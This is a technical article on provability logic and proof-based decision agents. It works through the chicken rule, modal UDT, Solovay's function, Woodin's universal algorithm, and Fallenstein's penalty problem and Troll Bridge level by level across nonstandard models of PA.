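They are also the same for Slepnev's 2011 agent, even though it need not be a modal agent, since it may search through infinitely many amounts of money. In each of the first N rows, the chicken rule fixes the action in every model at that level. Each sentence A ≠ i is therefore either true in all the lower models or false in every model of some lower level, and the two derivations above apply to it directly.

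If the chicken rule uses PA+k in place of PA, the pattern begins later. At levels 0 to k, every □_k φ is true and the agent takes action 1. At level k+1 the rule depends only on level k, where the agent took action 1, so the agent takes action 2. It takes action N at level k+N−1 and uses its ordinary reasoning from level k+N onward.

### Where the other actions occur

Benja Fallenstein concluded that if any agent that plays chicken does not really take action a, it takes a only in models where PA proves A ≠ a. In the table, the agent takes actions 1, 2 and 3 at levels 0, 1 and 2 because □(A ≠ a) is true at each level for the action it takes.

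The conclusion is correct if PA proves what each action leads to, as in the five-and-ten problem. Suppose that in a model of level N or above, or with no level, the agent found both the right amount and a wrong amount for an action a. Then PA would prove A ≠ a in that model, and the chicken rule would already have made the agent act. So in these models the agent finds only the right amounts and takes the same action as in reality. The agent takes a different action only in models below level N, where the chicken rule selects it.

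It can fail when the outcomes themselves vary from model to model. Suppose action 1 pays five dollars, while action 2 pays ten dollars if □□⊥ is true and nothing if it is false:

- At levels 0 and 1 the chicken rule makes the agent take actions 1 and 2. Since □□⊥ is true at both levels, so is "A = 2 → U = 10".
- At level 2, PA therefore proves that action 2 pays ten and that action 1 pays five, and it proves no other amounts. The agent takes action 2. But □□⊥ is false at level 2, so the agent gets nothing.
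- From level 3 on, no single amount fits action 2 at all the lower levels, because it paid ten at level 1 and nothing at level 2. The agent finds no proof and gives up, which is also what it does in reality.

The agent does not actually take action 2, but at level 2 it does, by ordinary reasoning. PA does not prove A ≠ 2 in that model, because the agent also takes action 2 at level 1. Fallenstein's conclusion therefore requires that PA can prove the outcomes.

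A forum commenter made a different claim about where the actions occur. According to the comment, only one action happens in models where PA is consistent, so all the others happen in models where PA is inconsistent. The table for two actions refutes this. The agent takes action 1 at level 0, action 2 at level 1, and its real action from level 2 on, provided that PA proves the outcomes. PA is inconsistent only at level 0. If the agent's real action is 1, then action 2 occurs at level 1 and nowhere else, and PA is consistent there. (It does prove its own inconsistency at level 1, which may be the source of the confusion.)

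For two actions, the claim is true only if the agent really takes action 2. For three or more actions, it is always false because actions 2 and 3 occur at levels 1 and 2. The commenter argued that an agent can mistake a peculiarity of certain models for an effect of its action. This concern still applies after the correction, because the models in which the agent takes action 2 can still be unlike the standard model.

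### Modal UDT by hand and by computer

Modal UDT has no separate chicken rule, but the same method applies to it. Suppose the possible outcomes are 10, 5 and 0, action 1 yields 5, and action 2 yields 0. The agent goes through the outcomes from best to worst, so it looks for proofs of 10 first, even though neither action yields 10. For each outcome, it tries action 1 before action 2.

| Level | First sentence that PA proves | Action | Outcome |
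| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | A = 1 → U = 10 | 1 | 5 |
| 1 | A = 2 → U = 10 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 and above, or none | A = 1 → U = 5 | 1 | 5 |

At level 0 every search succeeds, including the first, so the agent takes action 1 and gets 5. The first search therefore fails at level 1. The search for "A = 2 → U = 10" succeeds there, because the agent did not take action 2 at level 0 and the conditional is vacuously true at that level. The agent takes action 2 and gets 0, so this search also fails at level 2. The agent then looks for a proof that an action yields 5. It finds one for action 1, and because action 1 yields 5 at every level, it takes action 1 from then on.

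The table shows that the agent takes the worse action at level 1, even though it takes action 1 in reality and where PA is inconsistent. PA therefore does not prove A = 1.

Fallenstein and Nate Soares automated this kind of calculation in February 2015. They extended an existing program that worked out what the modal agents of *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* do when they play against each other. Fallenstein's *A primer on provability logic* had left open whether the same techniques would carry over to UDT. The new program takes a description of the world, a default action and a number k, and returns what modal UDT does when it searches for proofs in PA+k. When they ran it on a version of Newcomb's problem, the answer contradicted a result they thought they had proved on a whiteboard. They rechecked the proof and found a mistake.

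The program runs in polynomial time, so its running time is at most some fixed power of the size of the problem. This is much faster than one can expect for provability logic as a whole. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that deciding whether an arbitrary formula is a theorem is PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. The difficulty comes from formulas that contain propositional letters, and calculating an agent's action does not involve such formulas.

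The letterless case is fast because a box can change from true to false as the level rises but never back, since each new level only adds a condition for its truth. If the same boxes are true at two neighboring levels, the agent acts the same way at both and gets the same outcome, so the sentences inside those boxes remain true and no box changes at the next level either. From then on every row is the same. If the definitions of the agent and its world contain b different boxes, including any boxes inside other boxes, there can be at most b changes, so the row for level b gives the real action. For modal UDT in an extensional problem, b is the number of actions times the number of outcomes. The number of boxes also limits how many distinct actions an agent can take across all models.

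### Solovay's function

In 1976, Robert Solovay used a construction much like the chicken rule to prove the completeness theorem for provability logic. The theorem says that a formula is a theorem of provability logic if PA proves it whichever arithmetical sentences replace its letters. Saitou and Noguchi have proved Solovay's theorem in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of a proof.

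Solovay's proof starts from the possible-worlds semantics of provability logic. A finite tree of points replaces the models, and □φ is true at a point if φ is true at every point further along the branches from there. The levels work like a tree with a single branch, in which level n comes before levels n−1, n−2, and so on down to 0. If a formula is not a theorem of provability logic, it is false at some point in some finite tree. Solovay had to find sentences of arithmetic that behave like the formula's propositional letters in that tree.

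To do so, he defined a function that moves through the tree. It starts at an extra point from which it can reach all the others, and goes through the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. If the current number encodes a PA proof that the function will not end up at some point y, and the function can reach y from its current point, it moves to y. Otherwise it stays put. The diagonal lemma allows the definition to refer to where the function ends up.

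In reality the function never leaves its starting point. The tree is finite and the function cannot move backwards, so it has to stop somewhere. If it had moved, its last move would have been to some point y, made because it found a PA proof that it would not end up at y. PA would then have proved something false. The same argument shows that the chicken rule never makes an agent act in reality.

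The two constructions also match in nonstandard models. Let the tree be a single chain of N points after the starting point. At level 0 the function ends up at the last point of the chain, at level 1 at the second-to-last, and at level N−1 at the first. From level N on, and in models without a level, the function stays at the start, just as an agent with N actions gets past the chicken rule in those models. However, the function may move several times in the same model, while the agent acts only once.

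The level-by-level method can fail on trees with branches. Suppose two points follow the starting point and nothing follows either of them. The function ends up at one of them in some models of level 0 and at the other in the rest, so the level does not determine whether the sentence "the function ends up at the left-hand point" is true. By the normal form theorem, no letterless formula is equivalent to this sentence. If a world paid ten dollars for an action only when the sentence was true, knowing that a model has level 0 would not be enough to calculate the payment.

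## How many distinct actions are possible

An agent with a thousand available actions can take only one or two of them in the models where PA+1 is inconsistent. A comment on the forum post *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* suggests that, more generally, a decision theory has at most m+1 possible actions if PA+m is inconsistent. The commenter thought this could be proved by induction but gave no proof. For modal agents, it follows because a model's level determines the action.

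### One action for each level

A modal agent facing a fixed decision problem described by modal formulas takes the same action in all models of the same level. The models in which PA+m is inconsistent are those of levels 0 to m, so the agent takes at most m+1 different actions across them.

The number can be smaller because an agent may take the same action at more than one level. For example, if modal UDT tries the five first in the five-and-ten problem, it takes the five at level 0 and the ten at every other level, so it has two possible actions however large m is.

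No smaller bound holds in general, because an agent with N actions that uses the chicken rule takes a new action at each level from 0 to N−1. So for every m below N, the agent takes exactly m+1 different actions in the models where PA+m is inconsistent.

We can also read the bound in the other direction. Call an action possible if the agent takes it in at least one model, which means that PA does not prove that the agent avoids it. If N actions are all possible, levels 0 to N−2 have room for at most N−1 of them. At least one action is left over, and it occurs only at level N−1 or higher. (It may occur in models without a level too, but a modal agent acts there as it does at all sufficiently high levels.)

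For this leftover action a, PA proves "if A = a, then PA+(N−2) is consistent", provided N is at least 2. So if an agent has ten possible actions, one of them provably implies that PA+8 is consistent, even if the problem has nothing to do with logic.

The number of different boxes in the definitions of the agent and its world also limits the number of possible actions. With b different boxes, there are at most b changes as the level rises, so the agent has at most b+1 possible actions. An agent with N possible actions therefore needs at least N−1 boxes. N−1 can be enough, because if the chicken rule covers only actions 1 to N−1 and the agent takes action N when the rule does nothing, the agent still takes a new action at each level from 0 to N−1.

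### Several problems, or facts from outside

The comment is about a decision theory, which one would normally apply to many problems, and uses the bound to support a claim about winning N different problems. But the proof above covers only one problem at a time.

At level 0 the agent takes the same action in every world, because all of its proof searches succeed. From level 1 on, its action can depend on the world. For example, suppose an agent has actions 1 to N and possible outcomes u₁ to u_N, and takes the first action i for which PA proves U = uᵢ, or action 1 if there is none. Suppose also that there are N worlds, and the outcome U in world j is always u_j. At level 0 the agent takes action 1 in all of them. At level 1 PA is consistent, so it proves only the right outcome, and the agent takes action j in world j. The agent has at most two possible actions in each world, but at level 1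 it takes all N actions across the N worlds.

The bound can also fail for a single problem if the outcome depends on an arithmetical fact that no letterless formula expresses. Solovay's function provides such facts. It moves to a reachable point when it finds a PA proof that it will not end up there. Let its tree have N branches after the starting point, where branch i is a point xᵢ followed by a point yᵢ. Suppose the same agent is in a world where the outcome is uᵢ if the function ends up at yᵢ, and u₁ if it ends up at none of the y points.

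For each i, some model of PA has the function end up at xᵢ. Otherwise PA would prove that the function does not end up there, and the function would leave its starting point in reality, which it never does. In such a model:

1. The function has reached xᵢ. This is a finished calculation, so PA proves it.
2. The function moved to xᵢ because of a proof that it would not end up there. From xᵢ it can go only to yᵢ, so PA proves that it ends up at yᵢ, and therefore that U = uᵢ.
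3. The function has not moved on to yᵢ, so PA does not prove that it won't end up at yᵢ. There is thus something that PA does not prove, so PA is consistent and does not prove any other outcome.
4. The agent takes action i.

These models all have level 1. By step 2, PA proves that the function ends up at yᵢ. But the function could get there only by finding a proof that it would not end up there, and once it is there, PA proves that it is there and cannot move anywhere else. PA therefore proves its own inconsistency. So the agent takes all N actions at level 1 on one problem, although the bound would allow a total of only two actions at levels 0 and 1.

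### Acting on the first proof found

Modal agents ask whether a proof exists. One could instead write an agent that goes through the proofs in order and acts on the first suitable one. Here is a chicken rule of that kind for N actions:

```
Go through the numbers 0, 1, 2, ... in order.
Stop at the first one that encodes a PA proof of
    "this search does not select action i"
for some i from 1 to N. Select action i and take it.
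If there is no such number, choose by ordinary reasoning.
```

Like the ordinary chicken rule, the search selects nothing in the standard model, because PA is sound. PA therefore proves none of the N sentences, so for each i there is a model of PA in which the search selects action i.

All of these models have level 0. When the search selects action i in a model, the selection is a finished calculation, so PA proves in that model that the agent takes action i. But the search selected action i because PA proves in the model that the agent does not take it, so PA is inconsistent there. Across these level 0 models, the agent takes all N actions, while a modal agent can take only one, so the bound does not apply to it.

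In every model of level 0, every sentence has a proof, but which proof comes first can differ between models. One model may contain a proof of "this search does not select action 3" that is smaller than any proof of the corresponding sentence for action 5, while in another model the order is reversed. This difference does not affect an agent that checks its actions in a fixed order, because its choice depends only on whether proofs exist.

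The fixed-point theorem guarantees that a modal definition has only one solution up to provable equivalence, but it also doesn't cover definitions that refer to the order of proofs. A Rosser sentence, named after J. Barkley Rosser, is provably equivalent to the statement that any proof of it comes after some proof of its negation. Blanck (2017), in *Contributions to the Metamathematics of Arithmetic*, mentions a long-standing problem about whether all Rosser sentences are provably equivalent to each other. Sentences that are provably equivalent to their own unprovability are all provably equivalent to the consistency of PA, and so to each other.

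The search has one advantage over the ordinary chicken rule. If an agent reasons in a system that is consistent but unsound, such as PA + □⊥, the ordinary rule can make the agent act in reality, but the search can't. If the search really selected action i, the system would prove both that it did and that it didn't, and so would be inconsistent.

Some agents that act on the first proof found still obey the bound. If the search succeeds in the standard model, it stops at a standard number and gives the same result in every model. Suppose an agent in the five-and-ten problem takes the action a in the first proof it finds of a sentence of the form "A = a → U = 10". PA proves this sentence for the ten, so the search succeeds. The first proof can't be for the five, because the agent would then take the five and get 5, making the proved sentence false. The agent therefore takes the ten in every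 model. Modal UDT takes the five at level 0 if it tries the five first, so here acting on the first proof reduces the number of possible actions from two to one.

Once Slepnev's 2011 agent has passed its chicken rule, it looks for an amount u such that PA proves "A = a → U = u". At that point there is at most one such u for each action a, so it doesn't matter that Slepnev does not specify which to use if there are several.

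### Woodin's universal algorithm

The search above can stop only once, and it has only N possible results. Woodin's program, which can print any finite list of numbers in a suitable model, has no such limits. The full theorem also covers what happens after the program has printed something. It uses end-extensions, which are larger models that add new numbers only above all the old ones. A finished calculation in a model remains finished in every end-extension, so the program can't take back what it has printed. For PA, the theorem says:

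- PA proves that if PA is consistent, the program prints nothing.
- Suppose the program prints the list s in some model of PA, and t is any longer list that begins with s and is finite according to that model. Then the model has an end-extension that is also a model of PA, and there the program prints exactly t.

*A Potential Subtlety Concerning the Distinction between Determinism and Nondeterminism* (Woodin 2011) describes this as coding information into time. One could flip a quantum coin 10^100 times, write down the results, then "extend time" so that the program, still obeying the same laws, prints exactly those results.

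Woodin proved the theorem for countable models. *Computable processes can produce arbitrary outputs in nonstandard models* (Gitman 2016) credits Blanck and Enayat with extending it to models of any size. Blanck's thesis instead credits unpublished manuscripts by Enayat and Volodya Shavrukov. According to the thesis, Blanck and Enayat's paper, *Marginalia on a theorem of Woodin* (2017), proves the theorem for countable models of IΣ₁, a weaker system with induction only for a simple class of formulas.

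Hamkins gives the simplest construction, the repeated search with fewer and fewer axioms. In detail, the program works in stages, numbered from 0. At stage n it looks for a proof of a sentence of this form:

> It is not the case that stage n is the last successful stage and the program prints exactly the list r at it.

The proof may use only the first kₙ axioms of PA, in some fixed enumeration, where kₙ must be smaller than the numbers used at all earlier stages. When the program finds such a proof, it prints r and goes on to stage n+1.

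To see why any continuation is possible, let M be a nonstandard model in which the program has printed s, and let t be a longer list that begins with s.

1. All the numbers k₀, k₁, … used in M are nonstandard. At the last successful stage, the program found a proof of a sentence that is false in M, since that stage was the last one and the program did print that list. By Mostowski's theorem, the first k axioms can't refute a truth of this kind in M if k is an ordinary number. So the last number used is nonstandard, and the earlier ones are larger.
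2. Choose a nonstandard k that is smaller than all of them.
3. Let n be the first stage that fails. Since it fails, M contains no proof from the first k axioms that the program does *not* print the rest of t at stage n and then stop. According to M, then, it is consistent with those axioms that the program does so.
4. The proof of the completeness theorem shows how to build a model from a consistent set of sentences. Carrying out this construction inside M produces an end-extension N of M.
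5. The number k is larger than every ordinary number, so the first k axioms include all the real axioms of PA. N is therefore a model of PA, and in N the program prints exactly t.

If M is the standard model, one first replaces it with a nonstandard end-extension in which the same sentences are true.

Both the program and the chicken rule respond to a proof that something will not happen by making it happen. Hamkins reports that the logician Albert Visser compared the program to an exile who may enter a country only with a proof that they will eventually move on.

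| | Chicken rule | Search for the first proof | Woodin's program |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What decides the result | a fixed order of actions | the order of proofs | the order of proofs |
| How often it can act in one model | once | once | any finite number of times |
| Where it acts | levels 0 to N−1 | level 0 | level 0 |
| Different results at level 0 | 1 | N | infinitely many |

### Why the program prints only at level 0

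For the one-time search, a single finished calculation was enough to show that PA is inconsistent wherever the search selects something. Woodin's program needs a longer argument because it may print more after printing a list. Blanck proves the result for a version in which each new proof must have a smaller code than the one before. Gitman (2016) sketches a similar construction in *Computable processes can produce arbitrary outputs in nonstandard models (continued)*.

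The argument relies on PA's ability to check the numbers up to any given n one at a time. For each sentence φ, PA therefore proves "if one of the numbers up to n encodes a proof of φ, then φ". This does not conflict with Löb's theorem, which concerns proofs of unlimited size. PA also proves that, for each n, this implication is provable in PA, so we can use this fact inside a model even if n is nonstandard there.

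Suppose the program prints something in a model, after finding a proof with code n. Then PA proves in that model that it did. PA also proves that the program prints only finitely often, so there is a last printing. The proof that triggered the last printing has a code of at most n, and it concludes that the program's total output differs from what it is after that printing. By the fact just described, PA proves that this conclusion is true. This is a contradiction, so PA is inconsistent in the model.

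Hamkins proves a weaker result for the simplified program. The program prints nothing in models where PA never proves that a calculation halts when it doesn't. Hamkins adds that the stronger result seems to hold for this program too.

### From lists to actions

Woodin's program also gives us an agent whose choice is never settled. The agent takes action i if the last number the program prints is i, for i from 1 to N, and a default action otherwise. Every model has an end-extension where the agent takes whichever action we like, because we can always add one more number to the printed list. Hamkins calls a sentence a switch if every model has an end-extension where it is true and another where it is false.

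A modal agent can't change in this way once PA is inconsistent in the model. Every end-extension of a level 0 model still contains the proof of 0 = 1, so it also has level 0, and the agent takes the same action there. The agent that searches for the first proof also keeps its choice in every end-extension, even though its initial choice can differ from one level 0 model to another.

Hamkins also shows that for any infinite sequence of ordinary numbers, there is a model in which the program prints a list beginning with that whole sequence. The list is finite in the model, but its length is nonstandard. Since there are uncountably many such sequences, the program has uncountably many possible outputs at level 0. Gitman (2017), in *Computable processes which produce any desired output in the right nonstandard model*, describes a related result of Hamkins's. A single program computes nothing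 in reality, but for any function from the ordinary numbers to themselves, computable or not, there is a model in which the program gives the function's value for every ordinary input.

Gitman also restates Woodin's theorem as a fact about polynomial equations. There is an equation with a parameter n that has no solution in the ordinary numbers for any n. But for any finite set of numbers, some model of PA has solutions to this equation for exactly the values of n in that set. If a decision problem's rewards depended on which values of n had solutions, its description would not mention proofs or agents. A modal agent would still take only one action at level 0, but its reward for that action could differ between level 0 models.

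The result depends little on the choice of PA. Correcting an assumption of the 2018 paper, Hamkins noted in 2022 that if the program searches for proofs in a system stronger than PA, its output is empty in reality as long as that system is consistent, even if some of its axioms are false. Among weaker systems, Hamkins (2025), in *A potentialist conception of ultrafinitism*, notes that IΣ₁ also has a universal algorithm, and that the even weaker IΔ₀ + exp may have one too. *Tightness and solidity in fragments of Peano Arithmetic* (2025) constructs a related tool, flexible formulas, for computable systems that extend IΔ₀ + exp. A flexible formula can consistently be assumed to agree with any chosen formula of a certain complexity. So replacing PA with one of these weaker systems would not restore the bound for agents that act on the first proof they find.

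## Wrong conclusions drawn from inconsistent models

A proof-based agent accepts "if I do a, then u follows" when PA proves "A = a → U = u". By the completeness theorem, PA proves this exactly when the outcome is u in every model where the agent does a. For the action the agent actually takes, the standard model is one of these models, so the outcome it accepts is the true one. For any other action, all of these models are nonstandard. If they share a peculiarity, such as satisfying the statement "PA is inconsistent", and the outcome depends on it, then the agent accepts a false claim about what the action would lead to.

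This does no harm in the five-and-ten problem, because taking the ten yields ten dollars in every model. Benja Fallenstein constructed a variant where it makes the agent choose badly.

### A penalty that no agent can really incur

Action 2 pays $5. Action 1 pays $10, unless PA proves that the agent does not take action 1, in which case it pays nothing. If a₁ and a₂ are the sentences "the agent takes action 1" and "the agent takes action 2", the world is:

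- U = 10 ↔ a₁ ∧ ¬□¬a₁
- U = 5 ↔ a₂
- U = 0 ↔ a₁ ∧ □¬a₁

In reality the penalty never applies. If an agent takes action 1, the sentence A ≠ 1 is false, and PA does not prove false sentences about the ordinary numbers. An agent that always takes action 1, without any reasoning, therefore gets $10, while modal UDT takes action 2 and gets $5.

Fallenstein proved this with Löb's theorem. Suppose modal UDT tries action 1 before action 2 for each amount, and let C be the sentence "A = 1 → □(A ≠ 1)". Now argue inside PA:

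1. Assume □C.
2. Action 1 pays nothing if PA proves A ≠ 1, so □(A = 1 → U = 0).
3. Suppose A = 1. Since PA proves "A = 2 → U = 5", the search stops there at the latest. The agent can have taken action 1 only because □(A = 1 → U = 10) or □(A = 1 → U = 5).
4. Either of these, together with line 2, assigns two different outcomes to action 1, so □(A ≠ 1).
5. Lines 3 and 4 show that if A = 1, then □(A ≠ 1). This is C.

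So PA proves □C → C, and by Löb's theorem it proves C. PA therefore proves "A = 1 → U = 0". It also follows that the agent really takes action 2, since if it took action 1, C would imply that PA proves something false.

The level-by-level method gives the same answer and shows which models are responsible:

| Level | First sentence that PA proves | Action | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | A = 1 → U = 10 | 1 | 0 |
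| 1 | A = 2 → U = 10 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 and above, or none | A = 2 → U = 5 | 2 | 5 |

At level 0 every proof search succeeds, so the agent takes action 1. But PA also proves A ≠ 1 there, so U = 0. Because the agent takes action 1 only at this level, "A = 1 → U = 10" is unprovable and "A = 1 → U = 0" is provable.

PA does not prove A ≠ 1, and in every model where the agent takes action 1, it gets utility 0. The sentence "A = 1 → U = 0" is therefore not a spurious counterfactual like the one in Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems for agents that are part of their own environment. The chicken rule cannot help, because it only guarantees that each action occurs in some model, and here each action already does.

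Trying action 2 first does not help either. The agent then takes action 2 at level 0, action 1 at level 1, and action 2 from level 2 on. At level 1 PA proves A ≠ 1, because the agent took action 2 at level 0, so action 1 again yields nothing. PA is consistent at level 1, so the misleading model can be one in which PA is consistent.

### Giving the agent a stronger system

Fallenstein remarked that modal UDT still fails with stronger systems, but also that the proof works only for PA. These remarks conflict, and the calculation shows that whether modal UDT fails with stronger systems depends on the search order.

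Let the agent search for proofs in PA+1, while the penalty still depends on proofs in PA. At level n, □_1 φ is true exactly when φ is true at every level from 1 to n−1. If the agent tries action 1 first, the table is:

| Level | Does PA prove A ≠ 1? | Action | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | yes | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | no | 1 | 10 |
| 2 and above, or none | no | 1 | 10 |

At levels 0 and 1 every □_1 statement is true, so the agent takes action 1 at both. Because the agent takes action 1 at level 0, PA does not prove A ≠ 1 at level 1, so action 1 pays $10 there. From level 2 on, the agent's proofs no longer depend on level 0, the only level where action 1 pays nothing, so PA+1 proves "A = 1 → U = 10" and the agent really takes action 1.

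If the agent tries action 2 first, it still fails:

- At levels 0 and 1 it takes action 2 and gets $5.
- At level 2 it cannot prove "A = 2 → U = 10", which is false at level 1. It can prove "A = 1 → U = 10", which is vacuously true at level 1, so it takes action 1. But it took action 2 at both lower levels, so PA proves A ≠ 1 and action 1 pays nothing.
- From level 3 on, it proves "A = 2 → U = 5" and takes action 2.

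If PA+k replaces PA+1, the same thing happens at a higher level. The agent takes action 1 only at level k+1, where it gets nothing. So no increase in strength helps an agent that tries action 2 first.

Even the successful search order fails if we change the problem so that action 1 pays nothing when PA+1 proves A ≠ 1. At levels 0 and 1 the agent takes action 1, but □_1(A ≠ 1) is true at both, so it gets nothing. At level 2 it proves "A = 2 → U = 10", which is vacuously true at level 1, and takes action 2. From level 3 on, it proves "A = 2 → U = 5" and takes action 2 again. An agent that always takes action 1 still gets $10 in reality, because PA+1 is consistent.

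These failures do not contradict the optimality theorem for modal UDT. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that for every provably extensional problem there is some n₀ such that modal UDT does as well as possible with PA+n whenever n is at least n₀. Fallenstein suspected that the problem with the penalty is not extensional, and comparing two agents at level 1 confirms this. One agent always takes action 1, and the other takes action 2 at level 0 and action 1 at every other level. Both take action 1 at level 1, but the first gets $10 and the second gets nothing, because PA proves at that level that the second does not take action 1.

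### Third-person counterfactuals

The optimality theorem compares an agent with other agents that could have been in its place. Fallenstein's *Third-person counterfactuals* calls this a physical counterfactual and contrasts it with a logical one, which asks what would have happened if the same agent had acted differently. The two can give different results. For any agent with two actions, we can set up an "evil" problem that punishes whoever does what this agent does and rewards whoever does the opposite. The agent fails this problem, while a simple agent that does the opposite succeeds. But if the original agent had acted differently, the problem would have punished the new action instead, so the agent did nothing wrong by the logical standard.

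A counterfactual is first-person if an agent uses it to decide what to do, and third-person if someone else uses it to judge whether the agent should have acted differently. Fallenstein turned modal UDT's own reasoning into a third-person test. Action i *leads to* outcome j if two conditions hold:

- PA proves "A = i → U = j".
- PA does not prove A ≠ i.

The second condition excludes spurious counterfactuals. The definition gives no answer for action i if PA proves A ≠ i, because then there is no model in which the agent takes i. Nate Soares discussed an agent that has three actions but always takes the third, and the definition rightly gives no answer for the other two. If the agent takes action i in some models but the outcome differs between them, the counterfactual is ambiguous.

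A problem is *fully informative* for an agent if each of the agent's actions leads to some outcome. On such a problem, we call the agent optimal if no other action leads to a better outcome than the action it takes. Modal UDT is optimal on every fully informative problem. Suppose that j is the best outcome any action leads to, and that action i leads to it. If the agent found a proof that some action b brings a better outcome, then b would lead to that outcome, since PA does not prove A ≠ b. This would contradict j being the best. The search therefore stops at "A = i → U = j" at the latest, and the agent takes an action that leads to j.

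Full informativeness is slightly too strict a condition. The five-and-ten problem is not fully informative if modal UDT tries the ten first, because PA then proves that the agent does not take the five. Fallenstein therefore also counts a problem as *sufficiently informative* if there is an action that PA proves leads to the best possible outcome. Modal UDT then actually gets that outcome.

The problem with the penalty is fully informative for modal UDT. PA proves "A = 2 → U = 5" and, since the agent takes action 2, does not prove A ≠ 2. PA also proves "A = 1 → U = 0" and does not prove A ≠ 1. So by this definition, action 2 leads to $5, action 1 leads to $0, and the agent chose the better action. Yet any agent that takes action 1 actually receives $10.

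The definition does give a warning in another case where modal UDT does badly. Suppose action 1 pays $10 if PA is consistent, action 2 pays $10 if PA is inconsistent, and otherwise the agent gets nothing. With action 1 first, modal UDT behaves as follows:

| Level | First sentence that PA proves | Action | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | A = 1 → U = 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | A = 2 → U = 10 | 2 | 0 |
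| 2 | A = 1 → U = 0 | 1 | 10 |
| 3 and above, or none | A = 2 → U = 0 | 2 | 0 |

The agent finds a proof that action 2 pays nothing and, having found no better proof, takes action 2. Fallenstein expected it to find no proof and fall back on its default action. Fallenstein's point still holds, though. Action 1 pays nothing at level 0 and $10 at level 2, so its counterfactual is ambiguous, and we have no reason to expect the agent to do well.

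In the comments on the post, Fallenstein and a reader discussed extending the definition to allow proofs in PA+n for any n. This resolves the ambiguous case because PA+1 excludes level 0, and at the remaining levels action 1 pays $10 whenever the agent takes it, while action 2 always pays nothing. Under the extended definition, the agent should therefore have taken action 1. The extension doesn't help with the penalty problem, where modal UDT takes action 1 only at level 0, because excluding that level leaves no model in which it takes action 1.

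### Troll Bridge

Sam Eisenstat found a similar example, which Demski presents in *Troll Bridge* as a story about a traveller and a troll. The agent can cross a bridge or stay off it. If it crosses and PA is inconsistent, the troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10. If it crosses and PA is consistent, it gets 10. If it doesn't cross, it gets 0. (Eisenstat gave an earlier version in *a counterexample to an informal conjecture on proof length and logical counterfactuals*, and *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* counts both Eisenstat's and Fallenstein's problems against that conjecture.)

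The agent is in effect modal UDT. It looks first for a proof that an action pays 10, then for a proof that an action pays 0, and each time it tries crossing first. Let C now be the sentence "if the agent crosses, U = −10". Inside PA:

1. Assume □C, and suppose that the agent crosses.
2. PA proves that not crossing pays 0, so the search stops there at the latest. The agent must have crossed because PA proves that crossing pays 10 or that crossing pays 0.
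3. Either of these conflicts with C, so PA proves that the agent does not cross.
4. PA then also proves "if the agent crosses, U = 10". The first search succeeds, so the agent crosses, and PA can prove this too.
5. PA now proves both that the agent crosses and that it doesn't. PA is inconsistent, the troll blows up the bridge, and U = −10.

So □C implies C, and by Löb's theorem PA proves C. The agent therefore doesn't cross the bridge. If it had crossed, C would have been true only if PA were inconsistent, so the bridge would have been safe.

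Demski's proof leaves out step 4, which a reader supplied. It also applies Löb's theorem while still assuming that the agent crosses, and another reader pointed out that this is not valid in general. If we could always get from X → (□Y → Y) to X → Y, we could substitute □Y → Y for X and conclude that (□Y → Y) → Y for every Y. The argument above avoids this problem because C already has "the agent crosses" as its condition, so we can apply the theorem without any further assumption.

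The agent crosses only at level 0, so "the agent does not cross" is false there, and PA does not prove it at any higher level. For this agent, "PA proves that the agent does not cross" is therefore equivalent to "PA is inconsistent", and Troll Bridge is Fallenstein's problem with different payoffs.

The equivalence breaks down if the agent tries *not* crossing first, and so does the refusal to cross:

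| Level | Agent that tries crossing first | Agent that tries not crossing first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | crosses, gets −10 | does not cross, gets 0 |
| 1 | does not cross, gets 0 | crosses, gets 10 |
| 2 and above, or none | does not cross, gets 0 | crosses, gets 10 |

The second agent does not cross the bridge at level 0, because its first search finds a proof that not crossing yields 10. PA is consistent wherever the agent crosses, so PA proves "if the agent crosses, U = 10", and the agent actually crosses and gets 10.

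In the comments on *Troll Bridge*, a reader rewrote the agent without fixing the order in which it tries the actions, and Demski argued that the proof still works. The second agent in the table is a counterexample. Demski assumes that the agent crosses even though PA proves that crossing yields −10, and concludes that PA proves both that the agent doesn't cross and that it does. But if the agent tries not crossing first, it follows only that PA proves "PA proves that the agent crosses", not that PA proves that the agent crosses. At level 1 both of Demski's assumptions hold, and PA is consistent.

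The same reader had also argued that the proof fails if we change the agent's last instruction, which applies when the agent has found no proof, from "do not cross" to "cross". Demski accepted this, but the change has no effect. PA proves that not crossing yields a utility of 0, so the agent never reaches its last instruction.

Demski answered the point about the last instruction by changing the troll. The troll is supposed to punish agents that cross for a bad reason, so we may adapt it to the agent. A troll that blows up the bridge when PA proves that the agent does not cross imposes Fallenstein's penalty, which keeps modal UDT off the bridge whichever action it tries first.

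### Whether it makes sense to refuse

Demski finds it strange that the agent is certain the bridge would explode, and that it reasons as if it could make PA inconsistent by crossing. Demski does not object to the refusal to cross. A proof-based agent cannot know that its own logic is consistent, so one might expect it to avoid a bridge whose safety depends on that consistency.

One reader replied that the agent's reasoning is sane. The agent reasons that if it crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea. It would then have proved its own consistency, which only an inconsistent system can do, so the bridge would blow up and it should not cross. Another reader added that the agent is right about itself, since an agent with this source code really would cross only if PA were inconsistent.

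The reply is correct for the agent that tries crossing first, but not for every proof-based agent. Both agents in the table would need a proof of "if I cross, PA is consistent" before crossing. If the first agent had such a proof, PA could also prove that the agent crosses, and the two proofs together would prove PA consistent. The second agent has such a proof, but PA cannot prove that this agent crosses, so no proof of consistency follows. Since both agents face the same bridge and troll, the first agent's expectation of an explosion comes from what its search does at level 0 and is a poor guide to what crossing would cause.

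Demski's own objection uses chess. Suppose I can force checkmate in four moves by putting my queen in danger. I might reason that only poor players endanger their queens, that a poor player would bungle the checkmate, and that I should therefore not make the move. I am judging the move by what it suggests about the player, when I should first work out where it leads. After an exchange with the reader who had defended the agent, Demski conceded that it can be sensible to expect more mistakes after a move that looks foolish for independent reasons. The reasoning is circular if the move looks foolish only because one expects mistakes to follow. *Embedded Agency* has a similar example, in which an agent always takes the left path because it believes it would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. That reasoning is faulty if it is itself why the agent always goes left.

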